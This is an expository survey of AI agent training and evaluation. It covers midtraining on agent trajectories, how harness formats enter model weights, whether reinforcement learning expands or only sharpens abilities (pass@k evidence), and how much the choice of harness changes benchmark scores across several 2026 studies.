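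Other projects, like NVIDIA's, mostly measured what midtraining added to later agent training. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used about 150 billion tokens for midtraining. About 70 billion came from pull requests, mostly arranged as separate steps, such as finding the right file and editing the code. The rest was a set of about 20 billion synthetic tokens, with examples of reasoning and agent interactions, used four times. The researchers later fine-tuned the model on 5,016 trajectories that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced in SWE-agent. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the models in each comparison had the same later training.

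| Project and model size | Midtraining | Later training | Without midtraining | With midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 72 billion weights | About 150 billion tokens | 5,016 trajectories | 38.0 | About 46 |
| *daVinci-Dev*, 72 billion | 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests | The same 5,016 trajectories | 38.0 | 46.4 |
| *daVinci-Dev*, 72 billion | 73.1 billion tokens, including recorded runs | About 18,500 successful runs | 56.6 | 58.5 |
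| *Youtu-LLM*, 2 billion | 340 billion tokens, about 60% trajectories | The project's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 12.4 | 17.7 |
| Singhal and colleagues, 30 billion | 100 billion tokens, 10% trajectories | 100 billion tokens of agent fine-tuning | 59.7 | 63.5 |

*daVinci-Dev* measured the 38.0 in the first row and estimated the 46 from a graph in *Kimi-Dev*. The two projects are the easiest to compare because they started from the same base model. *daVinci-Dev* reached about the same score with less than half the midtraining tokens, and attributes this to keeping the files and edits together in one document.

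The third row is more relevant to the value of trajectories. When the team replaced the 5,016 trajectories with its own larger set, the score of the model without midtraining rose from 38.0 to 56.6 per cent. That gain of 18.6 points is larger than any gain from midtraining in the table. The two sets differ in size, in the model that produced them and in the kind of bugs, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the gain.

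Midtraining on all the pull requests added 8.4 points with the smaller set but only 1.6 with the larger one. The Python pull requests alone added nothing with the larger set (56.5 per cent against 56.6). The released Kimi-Dev model, which had also been trained with reinforcement learning, reached 56.2 per cent after fine-tuning on the larger set. Rebuilt records of software work therefore seem most useful when recorded agent work is scarce.

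Yang and colleagues measured this saving directly. The base model needed all 5,016 trajectories, about 400 million tokens, to reach its best result. Their final model, which had gone through midtraining, training on written reasoning and reinforcement learning, matched that result with 100 trajectories, about 8 million tokens. The version with only midtraining performed about as well as the final model once both had been trained on 200 trajectories.

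To find where the extra successes came from, the researchers had a language model label the steps in each run, and they checked whether the first complete repair would already have solved the task. Over three runs of the 500 tasks, the fine-tuned base model solved 484 with its first complete repair and 94 more by the end. The fine-tuned final model solved 605 and then 113 more. The earlier training had therefore mostly made the model better at repairing code, since 121 of the 140 extra successes came from better first repairs and only 19 from testing and revising afterwards.

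Midtraining on trajectories also helped the much smaller *Youtu-LLM* with web research and with conversations that require tools. Its score on GAIA, a test of research tasks, rose from 31.1 to 33.9 per cent, while its score on a test of function calling fell slightly, from 59.3 to 58.0. The version without this stage had less training in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trajectories as well as NVIDIA's does.

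In most of these projects, one language model learned from the recorded work of another. Imitation can pass on a habit such as rerunning a test, but it can't explain how the first model acquired the habit. Reinforcement learning is one possible source, since it doesn't need a finished example to copy.

### How a harness gets into the weights

A trajectory records a model's choices in the form that a particular harness accepts. NVIDIA's snapshot contains about 3.7 million calls to a tool named `bash` and 3.6 million to one named `execute_bash`, which do similar jobs in different harnesses. Other harnesses pass keystrokes to a terminal. A model that imitates runs from only one harness learns that harness's tool names and call format along with ways to fix bugs.

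Anthropic deliberately trains Claude on the formats of its shell, text editor, memory, desktop and browser tools, which it calls "trained-in". Anthropic says Claude calls these tools more reliably and recovers from errors better than it does with a developer's own tool for the same job, but gives no figures. Developers supply the code that runs the tools, so Claude's weights contain habits suited to programs that Anthropic may not have written.

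Instructions can enter the weights in a similar way. Yang and colleagues describe a system prompt for SWE-agent that sets out five stages: explore the repository, reproduce the error, edit the code, run the test again and check unusual cases. If a model follows this prompt, its recorded runs contain those steps, and a second model trained on the runs learns to produce them. The second model might then test its edits even in a harness whose prompt doesn't include that instruction. A user would see this as the model's own habit, although it came from another harness's prompt.

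An earlier report on Qwen3-Coder-Next had found that trajectories from one harness transfer poorly to others, so Singhal and colleagues used trajectories from more than ten. In the snapshot, 19 per cent came from Codex, 14 per cent from the open-source harness OpenHands and 1 per cent from Claude Code. The *Youtu-LLM* team also used several harnesses, and favoured runs in which the agent had only a shell because more complex tools build on the same basic operations.

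NVIDIA tested the 30-billion-parameter model in six harnesses after 100 billion tokens of midtraining and the longer fine-tuning. The figures are the percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved.

| Harness | No midtraining | Natural data only | With trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 59.7 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
| OpenCode | 52.0 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Claude Code | 46.0 | 50.7 | 60.9 |
| Pi | 45.7 | 48.8 | 59.9 |
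| Hermes | 43.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Codex | 42.1 | 45.9 | 61.1 |
| Average | 48.1 | 49.9 | 59.8 |

In OpenHands, the harness used for the main results, adding trajectories to the training mixture raised the score by 3.0 points. The average gain across all six harnesses was nearly 10 points. The trajectories mostly improved the model's ability to work in different harnesses, which testing in OpenHands alone would not have shown.

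Some of this learning seems to be general. Pi and Hermes aren't among the named sources in the snapshot, yet training on trajectories raised the scores with them by 11.1 and 6.7 points. But the snapshot is early and leaves some sources unidentified, so the model may have seen runs from both. The study also has no version trained on the same number of trajectories from a single harness, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the variety of harnesses.

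A developer can also build a model and a harness for each other, as the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team describes in *Let It Flow* (2025). The team trained its ROME model on more than a million trajectories and used its own harness, iFlow CLI, to manage what the model read during reinforcement learning. It then deployed the finished model to users in the same harness. ROME solved 57.4 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but that figure measures the model and harness together and doesn't show how much the joint development contributed.

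A harness is an add-on in the sense that a developer can remove or replace it, but training may already have put its tool names, formats and working order into the model's weights. The term is therefore misleading as an account of where the behaviour came from. In the notation *S*(*M*, *H*), the model *M* may depend on earlier versions of *H*, so a model can do better in one harness because it learned there, even if that harness is no better designed. A good score in a ten-line harness shows that a trained model needs little code around it when it runs, but much larger harnesses may have produced the runs it learned from, so the score isn't evidence that harnesses contributed little.

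## Does reinforcement learning create the ability to act or bring it out?

Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a way to check the results, so a model could in principle discover methods that nobody has shown it. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Training may instead make a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

### One training cycle

Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University documented the process in *GLM-4.5* (2025), their report on an open model with 355 billion weights. They first fine-tuned the model on examples that gave it basic skills in conversation, reasoning and tool use. A cycle of reinforcement learning on software tasks then has five steps:

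1. The training system takes a problem based on a GitHub issue or pull request and prepares an isolated environment with the project's code and tests.
2. The current model attempts the problem *K* times. Each attempt is a complete agent run.
3. A program runs the tests on the result of each attempt.
4. Attempts that pass earn a reward. If the model writes a tool call in the wrong format, the run stops at once and earns nothing.
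5. The training procedure adjusts the weights, and the next cycle starts with the adjusted model.

For web research, the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. In simplified form, the adjustment in step 5 increases

(1/*K*) Σ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) log *π*(*y*ᵢ | *x*), summed over the *K* attempts.

Here *x* is the problem, *y*ᵢ is what the model wrote in attempt *i*, *r*ᵢ is the reward for that attempt, *r̄* is the average reward and *π* is the probability under the model. As in fine-tuning on trajectories, the text that tools return doesn't count.

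Suppose the model makes eight attempts to repair `prices.py`, and two pass the test. With rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25. The update weights each attempt by the difference between its reward and this average. It makes everything the model wrote in the two successful attempts more probable, including useless commands, with a weight of 0.75, and everything in the six failures less probable, with a weight of 0.25. GRPO, a common method described in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the eight rewards.

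If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore select problems by difficulty. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a technical report on a newer model, describes training inside a software-engineering harness in batches of 1,024 runs, with 64 attempts at each of 16 problems. Before this training, the developers had an intermediate version of the model try each problem 16 times and removed the problems it always solved. *SWE-Universe* (2026) removed problems that were too hard as well as too easy, and allowed up to 200 turns per run. Its training raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual from about 32 per cent to a peak of 42.0 per cent.

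A gain of 10 points shows that the model succeeds more often, but not whether it has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### The argument from repeated attempts

To separate these two possibilities, researchers use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

In practice, researchers make *n* attempts, count the successes *c* and estimate

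pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked from the *n* include no success. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78 per cent. A low pass@1 with a high pass@256 means that a model can solve many of the problems but rarely does so on a given attempt.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

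| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the test problems, the model's success rate on a single attempt nearly tripled, while the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell by 5 percentage points. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on six mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. Tests of programming and of reasoning about images gave similar results, although the starting models in those tests had already had some training after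 pretraining.

The trained models solved almost no problems that the original models had not. Of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that the trained model solved. Of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved all but one of those.

A model given hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may reach the right answer by chance. The researchers therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school-level questions, and found valid reasoning for 24 of 25. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but the researchers checked this on only two problems.

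Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made good solutions more likely without adding new ones. This result is more likely because the model learns only from its own attempts. Pretraining guides those attempts, so the model mostly reinforces solutions that were already fairly probable. A model trained to imitate a stronger model did better than its base model at every *k*, so trajectories from a stronger agent may add abilities that a model's own attempts wouldn't.

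The researchers point out that the experiments were limited to models writing one answer and receiving one verdict, with no chance to revise the answer after feedback. They suggest that training with many turns of interaction might achieve more.

### Replies from mathematics

A fall in total pass@256 can conceal gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, including some on a separate benchmark, but more problems stopped being solvable. When the researchers updated the model only on the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Some of the changes in which problems were solvable could be chance, since a model with a 0.2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt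 solves it in only 40 per cent of sets of 256 attempts. Chance alone doesn't explain why total pass@256 rose after this change in training.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit that Yue and colleagues found to missing rewards. It argues that a model never solves the problems that would extend its abilities, so ordinary training gets no signal from them. The GLM-4.5 team had tried a partial remedy on a smaller experimental model. Its progress levelled off when training continued on moderately hard mathematics problems. It kept improving when the team switched to problems that it had failed in all 8 attempts but solved at least once in 512. This partly supports both sides, because the model got better at problems it could already solve, but only very rarely.

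The question remains open for mathematics. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) maintains that without outside exploration, training mainly reweights what the model already produces. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports changes in the distribution of outputs but not in the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. By contrast, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that training on hard problems most extends the range of problems a model can solve, although long training on them can make it forget how to solve easier ones.

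### Results on agent tasks

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a search tool. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning and another by imitation, using the same 200 HotpotQA questions for both. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts. On the search tasks, each attempt could include up to five rounds of searching.

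| Task | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Some questions require the agent to search in sequence. If a question asks for the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the person. On these questions, the trained model did slightly worse on a single attempt (33.5 against 36.3 per cent) but moved ahead as the number of attempts grew, which is the opposite of the pattern in mathematics.

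Zhai and colleagues take this as proof that reinforcement learning extended what the agent could do, but the numbers are small. After training, the model solved five problems it had failed before and failed one it had solved. If neither version had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time. On the mathematics problems, the model gained three and lost three, so the total didn't change. The evidence that reinforcement learning worked better than imitation is stronger. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine problems that the imitation-trained model failed, and failed one that the imitation-trained model solved. However, the imitation examples came from HotpotQA's annotations rather than a strong agent's work, so they may have been poor examples to copy.

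Zhu, Jin and colleagues provide broader evidence in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026). They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on function calling, database queries, programming with test feedback, and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid to reach a goal. The trained models stayed ahead of the original models as the number of attempts rose to 128. The same was true on Terminal-Bench, and results were similar with other training methods and two other model families.

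In both studies, "base model" means the model before reinforcement learning. Zhai and colleagues' starting model had already been trained to follow instructions, and one of the models in Zhu and colleagues' additional tests had learned reasoning from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The results therefore show what reinforcement learning adds to a model that has had other training, but they don't establish that the starting ability came from pretraining.

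### Why length changes the answer

The earlier calculation for a 20-step task works for any length. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently and without repairs, *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting *p*ⁿ = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length that the agent completes half the time:

*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*).

| Success per step | Length completed half the time | Success on 50 steps | Success on 200 steps |
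|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 7 steps | 0.5% | Less than one in a billion |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 95.1% | 81.9% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the same formula and shows that when *p* is close to 1, the length is roughly 0.69 / (1 − *p*). Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets a model manage tasks about ten times as long.

A model with *p* = 0.9 completes a 50-step task about once in 194 attempts. With 256 attempts it has a 73 per cent chance of at least one success, so a pass@256 test would usually count the task as within its ability. On a 200-step task, it would need about 980 million attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If training raised *p* to 0.99, the model would complete the 200-step task on roughly one attempt in seven.

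In a strict sense, reinforcement learning would create nothing, because a language model gives some probability to every token and would eventually produce any solution given unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues recognise that pass@*k* loses its meaning at astronomically large *k*, but argue that their limits of 128 to 1,024 attempts are realistic. This is a fair defence for mathematics problems that a model can solve in one answer. For a 200-step task, saying that the solution was "already in the base model" has little practical meaning, because nobody could get it out by sampling.

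By the same arithmetic, training needs a good starting point. With 64 attempts at the 200-step task, the weaker model has about one chance in 22 million of producing even one success to learn from. Midtraining and fine-tuning on trajectories help by making early successes common enough to reward. Developers can also begin with short tasks. At *p* = 0.9, a five-step task succeeds 59 per cent of the time, which gives plenty of both successes and failures. If practice on short tasks raises *p* to 0.99 and that reliability carries over to longer ones, 64 attempts at the 200-step task will almost certainly include some successes. The final model could then do work that the first would practically never have completed, even though each update only strengthened steps that the model already took.

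Zhu and colleagues measured a similar difference between steps and whole runs on Terminal-Bench. The starting model assigned the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own. But the trained model assigned the full text of one of its successful runs a probability about 10⁹⁹ (*e*²²⁸) times higher than the starting model did. This ratio exaggerates the gap in ability because it depends on the exact wording of the actions and reasoning, and the starting model might solve the same task in other words.

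### Errors that an agent can repair

Suppose an agent notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors instead of failing at the first one. The chance of getting past a step is then

*p*′ = *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

Suppose the agent's chance of getting each step right on the first attempt stays at *p* = 0.9, and only its ability to repair errors improves. With no repairs, it has a 50% chance of completing about 7 steps. If it repairs half its errors, it has the same chance of completing about 14. If it repairs nine-tenths of them, its chance of success at each step after repairs, *p*′, rises to 0.99, and it has a 50% chance of completing about 69.

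Steps may also depend on one another. An agent that misreads a file early on may base every later edit on the mistake. Tasks also differ in difficulty. If a model has *p* = 1 on half of a set of 50-step tasks and *p* = 0.8 on the rest, its average is 0.9, but it completes about half of the tasks, not the 0.5 per cent that the formula gives for *p* = 0.9. The formula shows how strongly reliability affects success, but it can't predict an agent's score.

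Zhu and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from recovering better from errors. They put the trained and untrained models in identical situations and sampled 16 next actions from each. The trained model's actions were better in only 42.8 per cent of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8 per cent in the programming task. After the researchers introduced an error, those figures rose to 65.7 and 67.3 per cent. The trained model also finished 38.5 per cent of the programming tasks with an introduced error, compared with 22.9 per cent for the untrained model. These comparisons are causal because both models started from the same situations, but the errors were artificial and the step-by-step tests covered only two tasks.

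Repairs take extra turns, so an agent that relies on them should lose its advantage when the harness allows few turns. The table shows pass@8 in per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model. The last column in each half is for a version that the researchers trained with a turn limit that varied between problems.

| Task and full turn limit | Quarter of limit: before training | Fixed-limit training | Varied-limit training | Full limit: before training | Fixed-limit training | Varied-limit training |
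|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Programming, 10 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| Function calling, 24 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Database queries, 10 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

Ordinary training helped on every task at the full turn limit, but on none at a quarter of that limit. Some tasks are impossible in so few turns, but the scores after varied-limit training show that improvement was still possible. The limit is a setting in the harness, like `MAX_STEPS` in the ten-line program. When the limit was always high in training, the model learned to rely on correcting mistakes later, which doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as payments.

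## How much does the same model's performance depend on its harness?

The turn limit is only one harness setting. Researchers have also replaced the whole harness while keeping the same model, and they report performance differences ranging from zero to almost 48 percentage points.

### The results side by side

Some of the largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that runs many models through shared evaluation software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. On a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of the tasks in SWE-agent and 34 per cent in HAL's own general-purpose harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites this gap and those for GPT-5 (46 and 12 per cent) and o4-mini (nearly 48 points).

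*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran five models in three harnesses on questions that call for web research and work with files. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four harnesses on office work in several languages. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 per cent on it in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

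Three comparisons of coding harnesses found much smaller differences on average. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared the harnesses of Anthropic and OpenAI with deepagents, which works with models from any company. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three open-source harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, Shandong University, 2026) compared Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent.

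| Source | Models and harnesses | Sample | Difference between harnesses | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL, cited by Zhang and colleagues | Three models, two harnesses | A subset of SWE-bench Verified | 34, 34 and nearly 48 points | The harnesses differ in many ways at once |
| Starace | Five models, three harnesses | 139 questions, three attempts each | Up to 28 points | A software fault spoiled some runs, and one harness had different tools |
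| ARC Prize | GPT-6 Astra, two harnesses | The semi-private set of games | 37 points | Two features changed together |
| Li and colleagues | Eight models, four harnesses | 67 tasks, three runs | 0.9 to 22.5 points | Each score comes from the best of the three runs |
| Arjmandi | Two models, two harnesses each | 80 private tasks, two runs | 1.25 points, in opposite directions | 95% intervals of −10.0 to +7.5 and −4.4 to +6.9 |
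| Vats and Golev | Two models, three harnesses | 50 command-line tasks, one run | 0 to 8 points | The 95% interval for the largest gap runs from 0 to 18 |
| Liu and Han | Seven models, three harnesses | 45 hard tasks, and 445 others for four of the models | Mostly within 5 points, with exceptions of 8 to 14 | Bounds of 5 points need the larger set of tasks |

The small average differences don't prove that harnesses are interchangeable. Arjmandi's interval for Claude Opus 4.8 includes an advantage of several points for either harness, and he doesn't claim they are equivalent. His 80 tasks were also an unusual selection. In an earlier trial of 256 tasks, Claude in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's got different results on 24. He kept all 24 and added 28 that both had solved and 28 that both had failed.

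### Faults and poor fits

When the gap between two harnesses is very large, one of them often suits the task or the model badly. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed HAL's data, explain that a model in HAL's general-purpose harness takes every action by writing Python. SWE-agent was made for repairing software. A harness with few features can still do well. In Liu and Han's tests on the larger task set, the minimal mini-SWE-agent averaged within 0.2 points of Claude Code over four models. GPT-5's 12 per cent therefore probably reflects a poor fit rather than a lack of features.

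The adapter that connects a harness to a benchmark also affects the score. Liu and Han describe a comparison in which the same model and harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 per cent with a full one.

The 28-point gap in Starace's study is for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two levels. Opus scored lowest in a ReAct harness, and the other two harnesses add a separate planning stage. A fault in the software that passed messages to the provider ended many of Opus's runs in the planning harnesses. The gap is 14 points if those runs count as failures and 28 if they are left out, because the planning harnesses then score higher. On the easier level, leaving out the runs that the fault ended shrinks Opus's gap from 13 points to 3.

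The ReAct harness had a web browser, while the planning harnesses had a search tool and a text editor, so some of Opus's gain may come from better access to information. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to control costs, and a planning stage might help less when a model already reasons before it acts.

The important difference between the harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 was what the model could carry from one request to the next. The Standard harness passes on notes the model chose to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and shortens long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize puts the cost at about $26,000 for the lower score and $19,000 for the higher one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect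 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

Neither comparison separates the two features. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. That setting should have left little reasoning to preserve, so the adapter's handling of the conversation may account for much of the gain. When Astra solved the same game at the same reasoning level in both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens in the adapter.

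TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 in that harness, so changing the model added about 55 points, and changing Astra's harness then added another 37. Even this very large harness effect was smaller than the new model's, although a score of 99.9 leaves almost no room for a larger gain.

Finished products can also be poorly matched to a model. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses that Liu and Han tested. When a response reached its token limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue but OpenCode did not. This ended 34 of OpenCode's runs, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts. The rise is consistent with the token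 limit contributing to OpenCode's lower score, but it could still be due to chance (*p* = 0.076).

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, giving OpenCode a lead of 14 percentage points. A developer who had tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which harness worked better with the other.

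*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open-weight models in five harnesses on medical tasks and measured separately whether an agent answered and how good its answer was. On calculations and searches through patient histories, the share of runs with any answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses for the same model. On questions answered in every harness, average scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons. In these tasks, the harness mostly affected whether the model's work reached the grader.

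### Different tasks and tighter limits

An average can hide opposite effects. Arjmandi's 80 tasks included 61 repairs to private company code and 19 problems from programming contests. On the repairs, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 37.7 per cent in Anthropic's harness and 46.7 per cent in deepagents. On the contest problems it solved 84.2 per cent in Anthropic's harness and 60.5 per cent in deepagents. Weighted by the number of tasks, the two differences almost cancel:

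(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.25.

The same agents would have produced a clear win for Anthropic's harness if the sample had included more contest problems. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, and 19 problems is a small group, so the pattern needs a new test. GPT-5.5 showed no similar pattern, since it solved every contest problem in both harnesses.

The result also depends on his time limit. After 20 minutes the software stopped an agent and graded whatever code existed. Opus reached the limit in 32 of 160 runs in deepagents but only once in Anthropic's harness. In 11 of the 32 interrupted deepagents runs, it had already written a correct repair. If every interrupted run had counted as a failure, deepagents would have scored about 43 per cent instead of 50, putting it nearly 6 points behind Anthropic's harness rather than 1.25 ahead.

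The harness can matter even more when the context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model a window of 20,480 tokens and eight minutes per attempt. One version of the harness kept the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when work stalled. The model fully solved 43 of the 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Larger windows make this help less necessary. When Wang, Zhao and Ding used normal window sizes, the harnesses summarised old material in only 2 to 5 per cent of runs.

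Harnesses that reach similar scores can therefore differ a good deal in token use, and on a tight budget this leads to different scores. The most striking figure comes from Vats and Golev, who found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source harness. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used a total of 28,142 tokens per solved task. It solved 24 of 50 tasks and averaged 18 turns, so it would have used about 13,500 tokens per attempt and 750 per turn. That is very little for a program that has to send instructions and a growing history each turn.

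Goose's total may therefore leave out text that OpenCode's total includes. Vats and Golev name differences in accounting as one possible cause of the gap, though they consider the ratio robust. The first version of Arjmandi's paper contained an accounting error, because his software counted cached input twice for deepagents. After correction, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness, but because some records are missing, it is still uncertain which of the two costs more.

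Liu and Han calculated costs from list prices and found that the harness's effect on cost again depends on the model. On the 45 hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost about 8 per cent more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends 800. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Because the history grew with each step, mini-SWE-agent, the lightest harness, used the most tokens with that model.

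### How much is noise?

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Most comparisons include only one run of each pairing of model and harness, so they can't separate a harness effect from this variation. Liu and Han repeated runs without changing anything and counted the tasks whose outcome flipped. On the 45 hard tasks, a rerun changed a median of 13 per cent of outcomes. Swapping the harness also changed 13 per cent, while swapping the model changed 26 per cent.

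Their second test was whether each harness reliably succeeded on particular tasks where another failed. Using the two Qwen models, they looked for tasks on which only one of two harnesses succeeded in each of two runs. The same harness succeeded both times on five tasks, and the successful harness changed on seven, about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models instead, the same model succeeded both times on 10 of 15 such tasks.

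Random variation between runs will produce a spread in scores even among equally good harnesses. Suppose scores vary between reruns with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is at the low end of what an earlier study of repeated runs found. The best and worst of three runs of one unchanged agent will then differ by about 2.5 points on average, and the best and worst of ten runs by about 4.6. The gaps in Starace's study are also differences between a highest and a lowest score, which can't be negative, so his finding that GPT-5.5's small gap lies just above zero is weak evidence of a real effect.

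The number of tasks matters for the same reason. With 45 tasks, Liu and Han would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, whereas with 445 they would detect a difference of 5 points four times in five. A single run can mislead even with a large sample. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost the same in all three harnesses in the first run. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, which was statistically significant, but the difference over both runs was 1.8 points and not significant.

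Li and colleagues use Pass@1 to mean the best run for each pairing of model and harness, which is not the term's usual meaning. Reporting the best run favours pairings whose results vary most, so the 22.5-point spread for Claude Opus 4.8, from 92.3 in Claude Code to 69.8 in Codex, is less exact than it looks. Still, a gap that large is unlikely to be noise alone, and the same is true of the 34-point gap in HAL and the 37-point gap in ARC-AGI-3.

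### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the large gaps that, for long tasks and leading models of similar ability, the choice of harness often affects scores at least as much as the choice of model. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. They define *HV*(*M*) as the variance of model *M*'s score across harnesses and *MV*(*H*) as the variance of scores across models in harness *H*, and predict that the average *HV* will often be at least as large as the average *MV*.

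They base their theoretical argument on control engineering. Because a model depends on the harness for its memory and feedback, they argue that staying on course over many steps is a property of the harness, which acts as the controller. A better model makes fewer errors, but in their view the response to an error does not improve with the model.

That last step is too strong, because Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a model better at recovering from errors. The harness has to deliver the error message, but models differ in how well they use it.

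Zhang and colleagues tested the harness's effect directly by running three models in three harnesses of their own on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each. The minimal harness had no retries, no shortening of the history and no checks. The improved harness added retries and shortened the history, and the full harness also added checks and the ability to return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
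|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

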